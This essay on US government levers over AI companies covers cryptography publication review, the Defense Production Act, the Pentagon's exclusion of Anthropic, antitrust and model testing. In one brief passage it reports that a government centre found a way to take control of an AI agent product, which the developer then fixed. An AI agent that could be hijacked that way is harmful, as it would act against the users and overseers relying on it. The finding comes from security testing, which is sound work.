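Every member of the group supported the plan except Davida, who called the NSA's efforts "unnecessary, divisive, wasteful and chilling". He argued that restraint would also hold back neighbouring fields such as computer science, that it violated the First Amendment and that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. Many cryptographers also thought that secrecy about research was bad for security. In a well-designed system only the key has to be secret, and people find flaws through public scrutiny.

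In practice the system was milder than Davida had feared. Fischer and colleagues report that the NSA asked to see only a few papers, usually wanted small changes or none, and sometimes helped researchers get secrecy orders lifted. But the system worked only if everyone cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox to suppress a paper on much faster encryption by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at the company. Xerox complied, but one of the paper's reviewers objected and leaked it online, and the NSA withdrew its request.

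Fischer and colleagues saw further obstacles to controlling AI publication in 2021. The field was much larger than cryptography had been, researchers disagreed about whether any AI paper was a security risk, and the government would have wanted to stop few papers, if any.

### How open AI research is now

The premise that AI researchers publish openly still holds for most universities, but no longer for the leading American companies. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. Anthropic was limiting access to a product rather than suppressing a paper, but it made the kind of judgment about misuse that a government reviewer would make.

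Cryptography again provides the clearest example. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found, among other results, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two US government standards. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. The outside readers included several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists from universities and industry. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks to break the standards as people use them.

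It is not publicly known whether any government body asked for changes to the papers, and neither Otto nor CIRG mentions such a request. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation said that Anthropic postponed publication twice, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), a machine-written news item. The first delay was for Thanksgiving, and the item gives no reason for the second.

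The government's role is clearer for a separate set of findings that remain unpublished. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. They had reported these to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, and they will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. This closely resembles the voluntary review of 1980, although no statute or published procedure seems to govern it. The government may also have gone further than the study group proposed. Axios reported that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the research itself, and that it was unclear whether all of them did, according to Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*.

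This cooperation is consistent with the 2021 forecast, since Fischer and colleagues expected it only in response to "concrete and compelling threats", and a weakness in widely used encryption is one. Their reasons apply less well today. They thought the size of the AI research community would make screening impractical, but a few companies now produce the results that worry the government most, and it can consult them directly. These companies had also become secretive for commercial reasons well before the cryptography findings.

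A company that hides its methods from competitors may still resist government control of its research. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that the two companies argued in the same statement against restricting cryptographic research by American AI companies. Johnson also reports that because nobody would name the affected codes, people online speculated that the encryption used by banks was days or weeks from collapse. By contrast, outside experts could read the papers on the lattice results and explain why the standards were still safe to use.

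The secret probably won't last either. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third could too. Other people similarly published what the government had tried to keep out of *The Progressive*. Withholding the methods mainly gives everyone more time to replace the vulnerable codes. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027.

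## The Defense Production Act, antitrust and the tools outside the list

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily consulted the government about their cryptography findings. The Defense Production Act (DPA) and antitrust law let the government pressure companies that won't cooperate. Fischer and colleagues ranked these two levers eighth and ninth because they saw little reason to use either on AI for security purposes and expected companies to resist.

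### What the act allows

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 in response to the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, four of its seven titles lapsed in 1953, including those that let the government requisition property and set prices and wages. Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept government orders and put them ahead of its other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the president pay for more production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains various other powers, including the legal basis for CFIUS.

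Fischer and colleagues found it "difficult to imagine" why or how the government would use Titles I and III on AI software, where quantity hardly matters. Using them on hardware seemed more plausible. The government might make chip companies give priority to specialised chips for military or space use, or put its own work first in private data centres.

Their reasoning has held up well for Title III. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least $13.1 billion in DPA appropriations since fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone. The largest items it lists are chemicals, strategic materials and munitions. The Trump administration has also used Title III for natural gas, including support for a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy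 projects*, 2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. A president who uses the act this freely could consider using it on AI even without a crisis.

### The reporting rule of 2023

Fischer and colleagues discussed only two parts of Title VII at length, investment review and the National Defense Executive Reserve. The reserve is a pool of industry volunteers whom the government can call into civilian posts in an emergency. They doubted that many leading AI researchers would join, given the hostility to military work among them, and noted that the reserve had been underfunded and badly run even at the height of the Cold War.

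President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used another power in the same title, which lets the government gather information from companies. The order required AI developers to report on their training activities, their model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule was final.

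The grid in "AI Policy Levers" had no lever for finding out what a company does with its own money, though the Defense Production Act provided one. The report probably missed this use because it treated the act as a way to make companies produce things.

### The threat against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the dispute that followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude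 was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of government work. He might instead use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

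Rozenshtein took this second threat to mean Title I, and he argued that its legality depended on what the Pentagon demanded. The easiest demand to defend is priority access, which would put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for Claude. The government regularly uses this power, including for software, and nobody in the dispute questioned it. But priority access would not have helped Hegseth, who wanted different terms rather than faster service.

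A demand for the same model without the usage limits is harder to classify. The government could say it was asking for an existing product, since the weights would not change, and that Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that it sold Claude to no one without those limits, so the Pentagon was asking for a new product. The regulations also let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who has written on how the act applies to AI, thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

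The later court record also helps the government on this point. Judge Rita Lin found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Removing them would therefore not have changed the software. The company's regulatory defence is also weaker than it sounds, because the Commerce Department answers to the same president.

The Pentagon could also have demanded a retrained model. A contract can't remove refusals trained into a model, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. But a retrained Claude looks much more like a new product, and by default companies may reject orders for items they don't supply. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, accepts that some agencies read the act as covering such items but argues that Congress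 would have needed to say so clearly. The government's best reply is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the DPA, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position. But the Pentagon would have faced a free speech claim if courts treated decisions about training as editorial choices.

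Hegseth never tested any of this. Baker had observed that a power can get results through consultation even if no one invokes it, and Rozenshtein thought the uncertainty might be deliberate. The threat failed when Anthropic refused on 26 February.

### Exclusion as a supply-chain risk

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March under section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces and under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and they reached opposite results.

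Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. She found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech and did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. She also found the government's conduct inconsistent, because Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before he declared it a threat, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards.

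The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation.

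Every AI developer trains new versions, so on this reading the refusal set Anthropic apart. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent. She thought the act was about sabotage and deception, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) likewise argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

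The case for the Pentagon is that an army can't depend on a supplier who reserves a say over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a weaker one for stopping contractors from using Claude in their own work for the Pentagon. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

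Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 act stands in the meantime. The docket lists briefs for Anthropic from retired senior officers, from employees of OpenAI and Google, and from Rozenshtein. Saif Khan, who co-wrote "AI Policy Levers", also joined one.

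The 2018 law meets all four of the 2021 report's tests for a lever. The report leaves it out, perhaps because the law's obvious targets were foreign suppliers such as Huawei.

### Whether Congress renewed the act

The DPA lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it to January 2026 and again to 30 September. The next extension came in a stopgap spending law, which took effect in early September and funds the government until 11 December, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A draft of that law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) also moved the DPA's expiry to 11 December, so the act was very probably still in force in early December 2026 and due to expire within days.

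In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would also limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would be a modest limit, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves, but under it Hegseth would have had to connect a dispute over contract terms to such an emergency or disaster.

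### Antitrust

Antitrust enforcers can seek large fines or ask a court to break up a company, so even the prospect of a case gives the government influence. Fischer and colleagues gave three reasons why this influence would be hard to use for security purposes. Law and tradition restrict the government's freedom to bring competition cases for other ends. The law also limits the leniency it can offer in return for cooperation on security. And it isn't clear that more enforcement would make the country safer, since smaller companies might be easier to bargain with but less able to compete with Chinese ones.

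Most of the large cases since then fit this view, because the enforcers argued about competition. The Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the British chip designer Arm, arguing that Nvidia could then deny rivals the designs they needed. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. In the case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped that demand in March 2025, citing possible unintended effects on the industry. That September the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search, but he barred exclusive deals for distributing Google's Gemini app.

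The clearest exception involves networking equipment. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying its rival Juniper, and settled in June. Axios reported that American intelligence officials had urged the settlement because a merged company could compete better with Huawei. If so, the government was lenient for security reasons, which Fischer and colleagues listed as a possible use of the lever. They also wondered whether the government might obtain AI technology through a settlement. This settlement required the company to offer a licence for the source code of Juniper's AI networking software, but to a commercial competitor rather than the government.

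Title VII of the DPA offers a more formal route to antitrust leniency. If the president finds that conditions may threaten national defence, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, and companies that act within it gain a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. AI companies could in principle use one to share information on dangerous capabilities, or to agree on tests that each company would run before a release.

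"AI Policy Levers" mentions this power in a single clause and does not connect it with antitrust. The power may outlast most of the act, since the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few provisions that do not expire.

### Contract terms, testing and voluntary commitments

Fischer and colleagues listed several more tools for later research, including technical standards, model testing and federal contract requirements. Testing a model before its release would directly serve safe deployment, one of the goals on CSET's list. It fits the 2021 report's six goals less easily, and the closest of them is gaining insight into AI research.

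The Anthropic dispute began with a contract requirement. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Rozenshtein writes that by late February other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work. The Pentagon had thus changed its terms with most of the industry without invoking the DPA. A July 2025 White House order had used purchasing in a similar way, telling agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

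Testing has developed mostly through voluntary agreements. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House to have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute later that year. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

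These tests have found faults. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the centre had discovered a way to take control of its ChatGPT Agent product, and that OpenAI had fixed the problem within one business day. The government learned more about a private model than a research grant would normally reveal, without needing any power to compel the company. But a company can withdraw from such an arrangement and decide how much access to give, while the 2023 reporting rule did not leave that choice to the developer.

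### The cost of pressing a company

The 2021 ranking rests partly on the premise that compulsion has significant drawbacks when companies lead the research. Anthropic sued within days and won one of its two cases. The government also had difficulties because it depended on the company. It allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from Pentagon systems, and in August, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it was discussing work with Anthropic on the company's newer Mythos model while defending the designations in court.

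Yet most of the cost fell on Anthropic, which told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It called the risk to a single company "relatively contained" and gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

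The premise leaves out competition among AI companies. Hegseth could tell Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and having those alternatives made it easier for the government to punish one supplier. Fischer and colleagues wrote in their discussion of antitrust that a less concentrated industry would have less bargaining power, but they did not apply this point to the DPA. The government's position is weaker when one company has something its rivals can't match, which may be why officials kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos.

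A tool is also harder to use when the government needs more work from the company. Reporting on a training run takes some staff time, while the government can exclude a company from contracts without its cooperation. An order to retrain Claude would have depended on researchers who could resign or do the work badly in ways that a Pentagon official would struggle to detect.
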